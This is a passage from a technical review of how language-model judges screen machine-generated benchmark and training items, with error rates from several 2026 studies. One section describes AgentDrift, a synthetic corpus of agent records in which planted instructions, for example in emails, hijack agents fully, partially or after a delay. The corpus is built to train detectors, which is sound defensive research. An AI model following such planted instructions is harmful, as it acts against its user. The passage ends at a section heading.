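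A pass rate of 99 percent could mean that nearly all the questions were right, or that the model misread its sources in the same way both times. No expert has reviewed the questions, but other models' answers hint at possible errors. On 202 of the 3,058 questions in the final bank, at least seven of twelve tested models agreed on an option other than the key. On 55 questions, five models chosen in advance from different families all picked the same option other than the key. Some of these cases will be mistakes that the models share, which the previous section showed to be common, and some may be wrong keys. The larger group is 6.6 percent of the final bank, whereas the screen rejected 0.8 percent of the first batch. Basit and colleagues queued both groups for expert review.

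A coded test in the same project looks for giveaways, such as a correct option that is longer than the others. It flagged 1,217 of 1,293 harder questions in an older pool. The key to such a question may be right, but a model can find it without knowing the subject. When Basit and colleagues generated new questions under stricter rules, the share in which the correct option was the longest fell from 68 to 7 percent. The accuracy of a simple classifier given only the form of the options fell from 66 to 36 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent.

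Model judges can also be too strict. *GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict how a software environment will respond to an action. Each label comes from executing the action. Every item passes twelve checks, some run by code and others by a model judge, which checks, for example, whether the visible history is enough to determine the answer and whether a different answer would be equally defensible. Six people with computer science degrees then rated 200 of the surviving items from 1 to 5, including 80 that all six rated. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rated almost the whole benchmark using the same rubric.

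All six people gave every shared item a 5 for whether the stored answer fits the earlier history. The model gave scores below 4 to nine of the 78 shared items in the release. In five of the nine, it recalculated a sum, a count or a code and got a result that differed from the environment's. In the other four, it predicted behaviour that the environment did not show. Because the stored answers come from execution, the model probably miscalculated in those five. If Saban and colleagues had rejected items scoring below 4, they would have discarded all nine, or 12 percent of the 78.

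The readers' unanimity is not conclusive either, because someone who knows that a program computed the answer has little reason to redo a long sum. Such sums are hardest in items with very long histories, which make up 945 of the benchmark's 1,632 items. Few of these are among the shared items. Execution also guarantees only that a label matches the environment. For 955 items, the environment is a simulator that runs rules the builders wrote, so a mistake in those rules would produce wrong labels every time.

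### A screen that rejected most of a sound corpus

For *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) generated 12,536 records of AI agents at work. The records are for training and testing detectors of cases where instructions planted in something an agent reads, such as an email, have taken over its behaviour. Each record gives the user's task and three to eleven steps. Each of the 71,024 steps is labelled as benign, as the point where the planted text enters, as hijacked, or as an attack that the agent refused.

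The records fall into six categories. In a full hijack, the agent never returns to the user's task after the planted text. In a partial hijack, it recovers after one or two steps. In a delayed hijack, a single hijacked step occurs among normal steps. In a failed attack, the agent refuses. Benign records contain no attack. *Hard negatives* also contain no attack, so every step is labelled benign, but they include legitimate content that looks suspicious, such as an invoice that has to be paid.

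The generator, the open model Llama-3.3-70B, wrote each record and its labels in one pass. Its written instructions fixed the order of labels for each category, so the records were labeled by construction. A structural validator then discarded records that it could not parse, that lacked a field, that used a tool the agent did not have, or that broke the rule for label order. It rejected 3,364 of 15,900 candidates. Of these rejections, 84 percent were for an unavailable tool and none were for label order.

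Even this exact check changed the mix of records. In the banking domain, the generator kept giving hijacked agents an email tool that banking agents do not have. The validator correctly rejected 2,160 of the 2,416 full hijacks there, and the job reached its limit with 256 of the 720 records in its quota.

After validation, the same Llama model reviewed every remaining record. It received a checklist for the record's category and returned "good" or "bad" with a one-sentence reason. The last column of the table shows what each category's share of the corpus would have been if a builder had deleted every "bad" record.

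| Category | Records | Rated good | Pass rate | Share of corpus | Share after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 4,000 | 3,582 | 89.6% | 31.9% | 72.1% |
| Full hijack | 3,136 | 112 | 3.6% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Partial hijack | 1,500 | 678 | 45.2% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| Delayed hijack | 900 | 13 | 1.4% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | 574 | 38.3% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% | 12.0% | 0.1% |
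| All | 12,536 | 4,965 | 39.6% | 100% | 100% |

The model rejected nearly all the full hijacks, delayed hijacks and hard negatives, but its stated reasons suggest that these pass rates don't measure label quality. Its most frequent objection to label structure was that the labels were in the wrong order, and a code check of every record showed that this was never true. It also objected that some attacks were "somewhat obvious" and that others "could be a legitimate compliance requirement". These are opposite opinions about how convincing an attack is. Most of its objections to benign records were quibbles about whether the agent had finished the task.

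The model did dispute the labels on the hard negatives, rejecting 1,494 of 1,500 and writing that they "contain suspicious content" and "should be labeled as malicious". It was misled by their resemblance to malicious items, which is what the category is designed to test.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain then checked 1,200 records by hand, 200 from each category, and counted a record as correct only if every step label was right. They found that 99.6 percent were correct, all but about five. Because they had not deleted any records, the sample included ones the screen had rejected, roughly 840 based on the pass rates in the table. Even if all five faulty records were among those, more than 99 percent of the rejected records in the sample were correctly labelled.

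Not all of these count as false rejections in the full sense, because the audit covered only labels, and a record with correct labels can still describe a weak attack or an unfinished task. The audit is also weakened because the readers could see the labels they were checking, and there is no figure for how often two readers agreed. Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan to have several people label a fixed subset in a later version.

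### What deletion would have done

Pinjari and Saint-Germain kept these verdicts as a possible signal of difficulty and did not filter the corpus with them. Filtering would have left 4,965 records. By the composition formula of the previous section, the share of benign records would have risen from 32 to 72 percent, and hard negatives would have fallen from 12 to 0.1 percent. The three kinds of hijacked record together would have fallen from 44 to 16 percent, and five in six of those left would have been partial hijacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 84 percent instead of 56.

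Losing the hard negatives would probably have done the most damage. They expose detectors that merely react to alarming words: 97 percent of them contain at least one of 26 suspicious terms, compared with 24 percent of benign records. The six left would be too few to measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on such material. At a pass rate of 0.4 percent, refilling the quota of 1,500 would take about 375,000 candidates, and the survivors would tend to be those that looked least suspicious to Llama, which defeats the purpose of the category.

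Label error would probably have fallen. The main fault found in the audit was a hijacked step only loosely connected to the planted instruction, and it occurred in delayed hijacks, a category in which the screen rejected 98.6 percent of records. If all the faulty records were in that category and the screen rejected them at the same rate as the rest, s would be about 99 percent and f about 60 percent, and an error rate of 0.4 percent would fall to about 0.01 percent. The screen would have achieved this by rejecting almost the entire category, without detecting any errors. A builder who tracked only residual label error would have considered the screen a success.

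Pinjari and Saint-Germain conclude that a model judge cannot verify labels of this kind without a structural check and a human reader. Their data support this only for one model and one prompt. The model, Llama-3.3-70B, is well behind current models and was judging its own output. The prompt shortened both the agent's reasoning and the text the agent had read, so the judge did not have the full records. It also gave a single verdict on the whole checklist, which included the strength of the attack, the realism of the setting and whether the agent completed its task. They did not test a stronger model that had the full text and was asked only about the labels, which might have done much better.

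The result complicates the idea that a model is lenient with its own work. Lu and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues, found that models tend to accept their own wrong answers, but here Llama rejected many of its own correct labels. It passed only 40 percent of its own records, although almost all of the records' labels were right. GPT-5 mini passed 99 percent of its own questions, and nobody knows how many of those answer keys are right. A low pass rate therefore doesn't prove that labels are bad, and neither rate could have replaced reading a sample.

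### Rewriting the instructions

Pinjari and Saint-Germain's first draft of the instructions described the labels only loosely. When they inspected the output, fewer than one in ten labels in attacked records were correct. They replaced the draft with instructions that gave an explicit rule for each category. For example, the rule for a partial hijack requires benign steps, one entry point, one or two hijacked steps and then recovery steps labelled benign. They accepted no records until the new instructions were in place.

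Screening could not have fixed the first draft. Suppose 90 percent of its labels were wrong, and a very good screen caught nine in ten of those while rejecting only one in ten correct labels. Out of 10,000 records, it would keep 900 with wrong labels and 900 with right ones, so half the labels in the release would still be wrong. The new instructions lowered e, the share of labels that were wrong before screening. The correct label order was not due to the validator, which never had to reject a record for breaking that rule.

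This is a builder's account, not a controlled experiment. Pinjari and Saint-Germain do not say how many draft records they inspected, and the two versions may have differed in more than the label rules. Still, a change from under 10 percent to over 99 percent is too large to attribute to a small sample.

The new rules fixed the step labels but not the tags that give the attacker's goal in each attacked record. A program drew each goal at random from six and passed it to the generator as an instruction, which the generator often did not follow. The behaviour that defines one of the goals appears in 57 percent of the records with that tag, and in 47 to 54 percent of the records with each of the other tags. The goal tags are also labels by construction, but no rule in the validator enforced them, and Pinjari and Saint-Germain warn against using them as answers in a classification test.

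Each record in the corpus is about an invented user with a company and contacts. The most serious flaw is that in four of the five domains, most users appear in only one category, because generation jobs that started at the same time drew separate pools of users. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a predictor that ignores everything the agent did and guesses the category most common for that user in the training data. In those four domains, it separated attacked records from the rest with 93 to 98 percent accuracy. A screen that reads records one at a time cannot catch this flaw, because every record can be coherent and correctly labelled. Pinjari and Saint-Germain advise anyone using the corpus to replace the names with placeholders or make sure no user appears in both the training and the test data. They plan to generate the next version from one shared pool of users per domain.

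## Human checks of accepted and rejected items

Pinjari and Saint-Germain could estimate their screen's mistakes because they had kept the rejected records and read some of them. Few other teams do this. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026), which presents a method for building tests of document search, gives the fullest counts. Eight researchers read equal numbers of items that a model had passed and failed, and the paper reports the correct and incorrect passes and failures for each of two screens.

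Readers in these studies usually looked for several kinds of flaw, not just wrong labels. In this section, s is therefore the share of flawed items that a screen rejects, and f is the share of good items that it rejects.

### Equal numbers of passes and failures

Cho and Lee start from company reports, patents and US statutes. GPT-5 Nano breaks each passage into single facts, and the first screen, also GPT-5 Nano, discards facts that are incomplete, trivial or only about the document's structure. A stronger model, GPT-5, then writes questions that need one to four of the remaining facts, with ten wordings for each set. The second screen discards any wording that fails any of five tests. The question must not refer to the document's layout, give away its answer or be ambiguous. The chosen facts must be enough to answer it, and all of them must be needed.

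Only the last two tests concern the label. A search system scores points in this benchmark by finding the passages that contain the required facts. If a question needs only one of its two listed facts, a system that finds only the passage containing that fact unfairly loses credit. The first screen checks no labels because no questions have been written at that stage.

For each screen, the researchers judged 240 items by the same criteria as the model, spread evenly over the three kinds of document.

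| | Facts | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected and flawed | 69 | 61 |
| Rejected but good | 51 | 59 |
| Accepted but flawed | 8 | 12 |
| Accepted and good | 112 | 108 |

Nearly half of the rejected items were good (51 of 120 facts and 59 of 120 questions). Among the accepted items, 7 percent of the facts and 10 percent of the questions were flawed. The finished benchmark may have a somewhat lower share of flawed items, because after each screen the model also ranks the accepted items and keeps only the best.

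Of the 240 items the screens accepted, 20, or 8.3 percent, were missed defects. This is the rate that matters to someone using the accepted items. Cho and Lee emphasise a lower figure, 4.2 percent, which is the same 20 items divided by all 480. The other 240 were items the screens had rejected, which can't be missed defects.

### How the even split affects the catch rate

Cho and Lee also report that the first screen caught 89.6 percent of the flawed facts (69 of 77) and the second caught 83.6 percent of the flawed questions (61 of 73). These percentages depend on how the sample was drawn. Taking half of the items from the rejects ensures there are enough rejects to read, but the share of rejects in the full pool may be very different.

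The flawed share of accepted items and the good share of rejected items do not have this problem, because each comes from one group alone. The catch rate s combines the two groups, so it depends on their sizes. If the screen rejects a share r of the real pool, the counts for facts give

s = 0.575r / [0.575r + 0.067(1 − r)]

where 0.575 is the flawed share of the rejects (69 of 120) and 0.067 the flawed share of the accepted facts (8 of 120). Suppose the screen rejected only 10 percent of the pool. Out of 1,000 facts, the 100 rejects would include about 57 flawed ones, and the 900 accepted facts would include 60. The screen would then have caught only 49 percent of the flaws, although the readers' counts would be exactly the same.

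| Share of pool rejected | Flawed facts caught (s) | Good facts rejected (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (hypothetical) | 49% | 5% |
| 43% (actual) | 87% | 26% |
| 50% (the readers' sample) | 90% | 31% |

According to the paper's appendix, the first screen passed 55.6 percent of the facts from company reports, 57.5 percent from patents and 58.0 percent from statutes, so it rejected about 43 percent overall. At that rate s is about 87 percent, close to the published 89.6. The screen lowered the share of flawed facts from about 29 to 7 percent by rejecting some 46,000 of 107,000 facts. Nearly 20,000 of the rejected facts were probably usable.

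The second screen rejected at least 52 percent of the question wordings in the three audited domains, because all ten wordings failed for 52 percent of the sets of facts. The appendix does not give the exact share, but this minimum puts s at 85 percent or more and f at 37 percent or more. Rejecting a good wording often does little harm here, because each set of facts has nine other wordings and stays in the benchmark unless all ten fail.

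Cho and Lee defend this strictness by arguing that losing valid content is better than keeping flawed questions. The low cost of the pipeline supports their argument, since the whole run cost $660 for 2,418 questions, or about 27 cents each. Rejected questions can therefore be replaced cheaply, but the replacements may not restore the original mix of items.

The main weakness of the check is that most items had only one reader. Each researcher judged 60 items, and the group discussed only about 17. When a reader was wrong and the model was right, the disagreement was counted as a model mistake. A reader who wrongly faults one good item in twenty would report six flawed items in a batch of 120 perfect ones, and the readers found only eight among the accepted facts. The true share of flawed facts could therefore be well below 7 percent. The 51 good facts among the rejects are harder to explain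 by occasional reader errors.

### Samples from the whole pool

A random sample drawn before screening needs no such correction, because accepted and rejected items appear in their true proportions. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* took this approach with its five sets of statements built from knowledge bases. Two authors each judged 50 items from every unfiltered set, and the screening model, GPT-5o-mini, judged the same items.

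The paper reports that in every set, each reader accepted at least 88 percent of the items the screen had kept, and that the screen was usually stricter than the readers. The exception was a set of statements about places, where the screen kept 50 percent and both readers accepted 46 percent.

The paper does not report how many of the rejected items were good, but the number follows from its other figures. One set contains chains such as "a golden retriever is a dog, every dog is a mammal, so a golden retriever is a mammal". Both readers accepted 43 of the 50 chains, including all 28 that the screen kept. The other 15 good chains were therefore among the 22 that the screen rejected.

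The same calculation for all five sets gives a range, because the paper does not report how many of the kept items both readers accepted. If an item counts as good only when both readers accepted it, 50 to 55 of the 114 items the screen rejected were good, and 8 to 13 of the 136 it kept were flawed. The screen caught 82 to 89 percent of the flawed items and rejected 28 to 31 percent of the good ones. These rates are close to those of Cho and Lee's first screen.

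The averages cover sets with very different false rejection rates. The screen rejected about half of the good items in a set of simple implications, 35 percent in the set of chains, and no more than 13 percent in the set about places. The model, criteria and readers were the same for every set. A false rejection rate measured on one kind of item may therefore be badly wrong for another, even within one benchmark.

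In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) screened machine-written questions about two technical manuals. They needed the questions to test a way of adding knowledge to a language model. Llama-3.1-70B scored each question and its stored answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers discarded every pair that scored below 10. This removed 26 percent of the pairs for one manual and 32 percent for the other.

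Three experts graded a model's answers to 50 pairs from each manual. As they graded, they could mark a pair as ill-formed if the question or the stored answer was vague, incomplete or missing context. They marked 24 of the 100 pairs, and the screen had removed 17 of those (about 71 percent). With so few flawed pairs, the screen's true catch rate could be from about 50 to 85 percent.

Bhushan and colleagues do not report how many good pairs the screen removed. As a rough estimate, if it rejected these 100 pairs at the same rate as the rest, it removed about 29, including about 12 of the 76 good ones (16 percent). The experts used the stored answers as the standard for grading, so they had no category for a stored answer that was clear but wrong. The 71 percent therefore measures how well the screen found badly posed questions and gives little information about how well it found wrong labels.

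Screens for training data show a similar trade-off. MeditronFO, a medical project, compared a screen with clinicians' verdicts in two comparisons. In one comparison, the screen caught 9 of the 10 items that clinicians had rejected, but it also rejected 17 of the 50 they had accepted (34 percent). In the other, it caught 8 of the 10 and rejected 11 of the 50 (22 percent). Ten flawed items are too few to show a real difference between catching 80 and 90 percent.

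### Checks on finished benchmarks

Other teams checked the final items, after models had tried to remove or fix flawed ones. In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write multiple-choice questions and check its work at each step. The model then answered each question several times. If its most common answer differed from the stored one, the model compared the reasoning behind both answers and chose the final label. This pipeline can relabel items, so it is not reject-only.

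The team then read 80 finished items chosen at random and found six flawed ones, three with the wrong label and three with no correct option. Another model, Qwen-Plus, flagged five of the 80, including three of the six flawed ones. Yuan and colleagues used Qwen-Plus only to measure quality. As a reject-only screen, it would have removed half of the flawed items and two of the 74 good ones, lowering the flawed share from 7.5 to 4 percent. Six flawed items are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as low as 12 percent or as high as 88. These six were also probably harder to spot than most flawed items, because the generator had already had several chances to correct its mistakes.

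Yuan and colleagues found a likely source of false rejections when they used Qwen-Plus to score MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers they assumed to be correct. Every problem should have received a full score for correctness, but harder problems scored lower. Qwen-Plus wrote longer analyses for harder problems, and longer analyses went with lower scores. Difficulty had no significant effect once the team controlled for the length of the analysis, and they concluded that a long analysis gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. They could correct for this statistically because they were comparing average scores, but a screen judges items one at a time, so a fixed cut-off would tend to discard more of the good items that are hard.

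They also argue that flawed items don't necessarily change which of two models scores higher. If both models score equally well on the flawed items, those items only shrink the gap between them. With 7.5 percent of items flawed, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 9.25. The assumption of equal scores fails when only one model shares the generator's mistakes.

*DSEffi-Bench* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to filter posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, before turning them into data-science tasks. One filter reduced 17,257 posts to 5,850 by asking whether the question was relevant, and another reduced these to 4,360 by asking whether the answer was usable. To calibrate the filters, two of the authors independently marked 385 posts at each stage as "accept" or "reject". The paper reports agreement of 0.93 for the first stage and 0.71 for the second, measured by Cohen's kappa:

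κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. As the paper describes it, the reported values measure agreement between the two authors. They show that people can apply the criteria consistently, especially the first set, but not that Claude applied them correctly. The paper gives no error rates for either filter.

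Kappa between a screen and its human readers, like any single agreement figure, does not separate false rejections from false acceptances. For Cho and Lee's first screen, kappa is about 0.5 on the evenly split sample, and 51 of the 59 disagreements were false rejections.

A later step in *DSEffi-Bench* gives more evidence of what the screens missed. After a model had turned the posts into tasks, GPT-5.4 scored them and removed the weak ones. Two authors then worked down from the highest-scoring tasks and wrote their own solutions, which is a closer check than reading. They discarded 247 of the first 1,247 tasks, or 20 percent. Some were ambiguous, and in others the authors' solution was not clearly faster than a naive one, which makes a task useless for a benchmark about speed. They also revised some of the tasks they kept, so at least a fifth of these high-scoring tasks were unusable as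 they stood.

Wang (2026) checked 420 items from *MIRROR*, a benchmark that tests whether models know their own limits, without seeing the automated scores, and disagreed with those scores on 42 items. In 40 of these cases, the scoring program had misread a tested model's response. Of the other two items, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong label. The label error rate was therefore 0.2 percent, but it would have been 10 percent if every disagreement had counted as a label error. The lower figure depends on Wang's judgement, because Wang also sorted the disagreements after seeing both verdicts.

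The 420 included no items that a screen had rejected, so the check can't measure how well a screen works. Wang also had a model check whether each half of 297 two-part tasks tested its intended skill. The model flagged 54 tasks, or 18 percent. Wang kept them all and reports no human reading of them, so we can't know whether removing them would have improved the benchmark.

### The results together

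| Study | Readers | Items read | Flawed items caught (s) | Good items rejected (f) | Flawed share of accepted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Lee, facts | Eight researchers, mostly one per item | 240, half of them rejected | 87% | 26% | 7% |
| Cho and Lee, questions | Same | 240, half of them rejected | At least 85% | At least 37% | 10% |
| *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* | Two authors | 250 from the whole pool | 82–89% | 28–31% | 6–10% |
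| Bhushan and colleagues | Three experts | 100 from the whole pool | 71% | Not reported; roughly 16% | Roughly 10% |
| MeditronFO | Clinicians | 10 bad and 50 good items | 90% and 80% | 34% and 22% | Unknown |
| Yuan and colleagues | The authors | 80 finished items | 50% | 3% | 4% |
| *DSEffi-Bench*, final step | Two authors | 1,247 accepted tasks | Unknown | Unknown | At least 20% |
| Wang | The author | 420, none rejected | Unknown | Unknown | 0.5% |

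Wherever both rates are known, s is well above f, so the screens lowered the share of flawed items. In the first three rows, that share fell from around 30 percent to between 6 and 10 percent. But these screens also rejected at least a quarter of the good items, and 40 to 50 percent of the items they rejected were good.

Only four of the seven projects report enough to work out both kinds of mistake. Of the other three, Bhushan and colleagues report only the flaws caught, *DSEffi-Bench* does not compare its filters' decisions with the readers' verdicts, and Wang read no rejected items. The readers in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* and those of Saban and colleagues, both described in the previous section, also saw only items that had passed.

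Reading only accepted items shows how many flaws remain, but not whether the screen removed any. Suppose readers find that 3 percent of the accepted items are flawed. The generator may have produced 3 percent flawed items, and the screen may have rejected items at random. Or the generator may have produced 30 percent flawed items, and the screen may have rejected about 94 percent of those along with 10 percent of the good items. Dropping the screen would leave the flaw rate unchanged in the first case but raise it to 30 percent in the second.

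### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation comes from how strict the screens are. Qwen-Plus flagged only 6 percent of the items that Yuan and colleagues read, so it could not have rejected many good ones. The screens in the first three rows rejected over 40 percent of their pools. Strictness rises quickly when an item must pass several tests. If Cho and Lee's five tests each wrongly and independently failed 9 percent of good questions, together they would reject 38 percent of them. Bhushan and colleagues were similarly strict, accepting only items with a perfect score of 10.

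How often a judge catches a flaw also depends on the kind of flaw. A question with missing context looks odd on a first reading, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem can be found only by solving the problem. This may partly explain why Yuan and colleagues' judge had the lowest catch rate, although six flawed items are too few to tell. None of these studies reports a separate catch rate for wrong labels, which is the number benchmark builders would most like to know.

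The subject matter also affects how much a screen rejects. Cho and Lee's first screen passed 73 percent of facts from Wikipedia and 56 to 58 percent of facts from the specialised documents. They attribute this to Wikipedia's cleaner text. However, they read no Wikipedia items, so the screen may also reject more good facts when the language is technical.

Finally, every rate in the table depends on whose judgement counts as correct. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* counts an item as good only if both readers accepted it. If one reader's approval were enough, more of the rejected items might count as good. Cho and Lee's readers used the same criteria as the model, so their check can't expose flaws that the criteria leave out. Readers can also be wrong. Chan and colleagues concluded that most of the verdicts they reviewed from their hired checkers were wrong, so a screen tested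 against those checkers could have scored badly for making correct decisions.

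## How screening changes difficulty and model scores

In the human checks above, some screens rejected a quarter or more of the good items. If those items are a random share of the good ones, losing them wastes money but doesn't change model scores. If they are mostly items that language models get wrong, the benchmark becomes easier and every model tested on it looks better than it is. Telling these cases apart requires human judgments that identify the good items among the rejected ones, and model scores on those items. Tang and Qu (2026) had both kinds of data for *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*.

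### Sentence pairs with every human vote

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". The label marks the sentence meant to be acceptable, and a language model gets the pair right if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

Tang and Qu used two public collections of sentence pairs that include each person's choice between the sentences in a pair. For 348 pairs from BLiMP, an English test, about 20 crowd workers per pair chose the more natural sentence. For 1,693 pairs from QFrBLiMP, a test of Quebec French, 12 native speakers chose the sentence they found well written. A pair is *supported* if more than half of its judges chose the intended sentence. The judges did not support 19 of the English pairs and 112 of the French ones. The labels on those pairs may still be right, because dialects differ and some sentences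 are borderline.

Only BLiMP is machine-generated. A program built its pairs from templates that linguists wrote, so the templates determine the labels. People made the French pairs by editing sentences from an official language guide.

Three models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) then screened every pair in three formats:

- In the forced-choice format, the model picks the more natural sentence without knowing the label, which amounts to blind solving.
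- In the rating format, it scores each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and the screen flags the pair unless the intended sentence scores higher.
- In the third format, it sees the label and predicts whether most native speakers would agree with it.

Tang and Qu also took a majority vote of the three forced choices. For comparison, they repeatedly drew one, three or five of a pair's human judges at random and treated them as a screen. They scored both people and models against the remaining judges. They fixed their main tests before seeing any results, but added the third format later.

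### High agreement and poor detection

On BLiMP, the forced-choice models agreed with the human majority on 94 to 95 percent of pairs, compared with 93 percent for five people and 87 percent for one person. But the models flagged only 9 to 20 percent of the unsupported pairs, while one person flagged 47 percent.

These results are compatible because most of the labels are right, so approving every pair would give about 94.5 percent agreement. The forced-choice models came close to doing that. Their majority vote flagged only six pairs, two of which were unsupported. One person disagrees with the majority far more often, which lowers agreement, but some of those disagreements fall on unsupported pairs. Adding people doesn't catch more unsupported pairs (three people catch 46 percent), but it reduces false alarms, raising the share of flags that are correct from 16 percent with one person to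 32 percent with five.

The rating format caught more of the unsupported pairs (38 to 52 percent of the English and 68 to 75 percent of the French), but it also flagged many more supported ones. On BLiMP, showing the model the label gave intermediate results. On a measure that combines missed pairs and false alarms, no model in any format matched three people on either collection, and the best model did about as well as one person. However, the planned comparison between the best model and three people was inconclusive because there were only 19 unsupported English pairs.

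### What happened to the scores

For the main test, Tang and Qu used Gemini's ratings as the filter because those ratings had the best combined score on BLiMP. Judged by s and f alone, the filter was useful. It flagged 85 of the 112 unsupported French pairs (76 percent) and 341 of the 1,581 supported ones (22 percent). Deleting every flagged pair would lower the share of unsupported labels from 6.6 to 2.1 percent.

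But the 341 supported pairs were not a random sample. Tang and Qu tested ten open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Across both languages, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on supported pairs that the filter flagged than on those it accepted (95 percent interval: 15.8 to 22.1). The gap appeared for all ten models with each of the seven screens in the original plan. It was still 16.4 points among pairs with at least three-quarters support, so borderline pairs don't explain it.

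The sentences in one French pair differ only in using "matériaux" or "médiums" for a painter's oils and acrylics. Eleven of the twelve native speakers chose "matériaux", the intended word, but eight of the ten tested models preferred "médiums". All seven screens flagged the pair. Deleting it would remove a mistake that most of these models make but few people do. The screens also missed pairs that divided people. Half of the English judges preferred "James is apt to flee from" to the intended "James is pleasant to flee from", and no screen flagged that pair.

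Tang and Qu measured the effect on scores by deleting the flagged pairs. As a baseline, they separately deleted the same number of pairs at random. Random deletion changes a score only by chance, so any larger change comes from which pairs the filter picks. Deleting the flagged pairs raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, while random deletion left it unchanged.

Part of that rise corrects scores that were unfairly low, because some of the deleted pairs had labels that people reject. On the French pairs, the ten models averaged 81.9 percent before filtering. Deleting only the 112 unsupported pairs raised the average to 84.4 percent, while the LLM filter raised it to 87.8 percent. So a little over half of the LLM filter's 5.9-point increase went beyond what human judgment justified.

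Tang and Qu then repeated the test in Dutch, with the filter, models and criteria fixed in advance. BLiMP-NL has 756 human-written pairs with human ratings. The raters scored sentences individually, so a pair counts as "supported" here if the intended sentence tended to get higher ratings. The supported pairs that the filter flagged were 13.4 points harder, and deleting all flagged pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than removing pairs at random.

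| | BLiMP (English) | QFrBLiMP (French) | BLiMP-NL (Dutch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 348 | 1,693 | 756 |
| Unsupported pairs | 19 | 112 | 38 |
| Pairs flagged by the main filter | 31 | 426 | 69 |
| Supported pairs among those flagged | 23 | 341 | 50 |
| How much harder the flagged supported pairs were | 15.7 points | 19.1 points | 13.4 points |
| Score after LLM filtering minus score after human filtering | 0.0 | +3.4 | +0.1 |

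The last row limits the conclusion, because in English and Dutch the LLM filter and the human judgments led to the same average score. The LLM-filtered version was easier only in French, where the filter removed a quarter of the pairs. BLiMP is the only machine-generated collection of the three, and its gap is based on only 23 pairs, with an interval from about 3 to 29 points. The evidence for machine-generated items is therefore much weaker than the headline figure makes it look.

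In the two original collections, at most two of the 45 pairs of models changed places in the rankings under any filter. Filtering therefore does little harm to comparisons between models, but it may overstate how well they have mastered a piece of grammar.

### People flag hard pairs too

Any judge's disagreement may mark a pair as hard. Tang and Qu checked this after the main test by having one randomly drawn person flag pairs and using the remaining judges to decide which pairs were supported. The supported pairs that one person flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models than the rest. With three people voting, the gap was 21.7 points.

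Human disagreement therefore explains much of the effect. In the English and French data, all seven LLM screens had a larger gap than one person's, by 5 to 19 points. The main filter's gap was about the same as three people's, and only the forced-choice screens tended to exceed it. When the models saw the label, their gap was close to one person's. In Dutch, the LLM screens again had larger gaps than one person's, but the difference was clear for only one of the seven, which had flagged just six supported pairs.

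The likely cause is that screens and tested models learn from similar text and so share preferences, much as the models in the earlier studies shared errors, but the data show only that their preferences coincide. Tang and Qu tested only open models with up to 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect for current frontier models is unknown.

### The case for dropping the hardest items

The opposite concern is that items are hard because their labels are wrong. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) acted on this concern in *RankJudge*, whose pipeline generates tests for models that judge conversations. Each item has two conversations about the same document. GPT-5.5 writes both and is told to put one flaw of a given type into one turn of one of them. The label comes from how the item was made and gives the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. A tested judge has to get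 all three right.

GPT-5.5 also screens the items in three reject-only steps, and it can see each item's label. It first checks that the outline of the two conversations is coherent and fits the label. It then checks that the finished conversations follow the outline and that the flaw appears only in the planned turn. Finally, it extracts every factual claim, compares it with the document, and rejects the item if any claim outside the flawed turn is unsupported. The three steps rejected 6, 163 and 210 of the 1,200 items, leaving 821.

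The second check rejected 130 of the 174 items whose flaw was a disorganised answer, but none of those whose flaw was an unnecessary refusal. Judges found disorganised answers among the hardest flaws to identify and unnecessary refusals among the easiest. GPT-5.5's stated reason was usually that the supposedly disorganised answer was clear, so many of these rejections may be right. The paper does not report that anyone read the rejected items, so we cannot tell how many were good.

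Next, 21 judge models answered the remaining items. The *RankJudge* team dropped 118 items on which all 21 succeeded or all failed, because these say nothing about which judge is better. They rated the other 703 with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each item as an opponent:

probability that a judge is right = θ(judge) / (θ(judge) + θ(item))

A larger θ means a stronger judge or a harder item. The team removed 17 items that people had found faulty and then the hardest 5 percent (34 items), which left 652.

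They based this last cut on a human audit of 120 of the 703 items, in which they found 17 with a wrong or ambiguous label, mostly among the hardest. The audit was more likely to find errors there because the readers could see all 21 judges' verdicts and were told to start with items that most judges had missed and to skim those on which the judges agreed with the label. They could easily have missed a wrong label on an easy item. Each item had only one reader. They call the sample random in the main text, but they write in an appendix that the readers worked through a slice suspected of being noisy, so the 14 percent error rate may not apply to the other items.

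A second experiment has a similar weakness. The team fine-tuned a small model on 100 items from each of three difficulty bands, and it scored more than twice as high after training on the easiest band as after training on the hardest. Wrong labels would produce that result, but so would correct examples that are too difficult for a small model to learn from.

The cut also changed the mix of items. Of the 34 hardest items, 23 showed the same flaw, an assistant that answers an ambiguous question instead of asking what the user means. This flaw also appeared in 11 of the 17 faulty items, so removing some of those 23 was probably right, though nobody reports how many were faulty. Putting the hardest items back barely changed the judges' ranking (a rank correlation of at least 0.997).

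### Why failure does not identify a bad label

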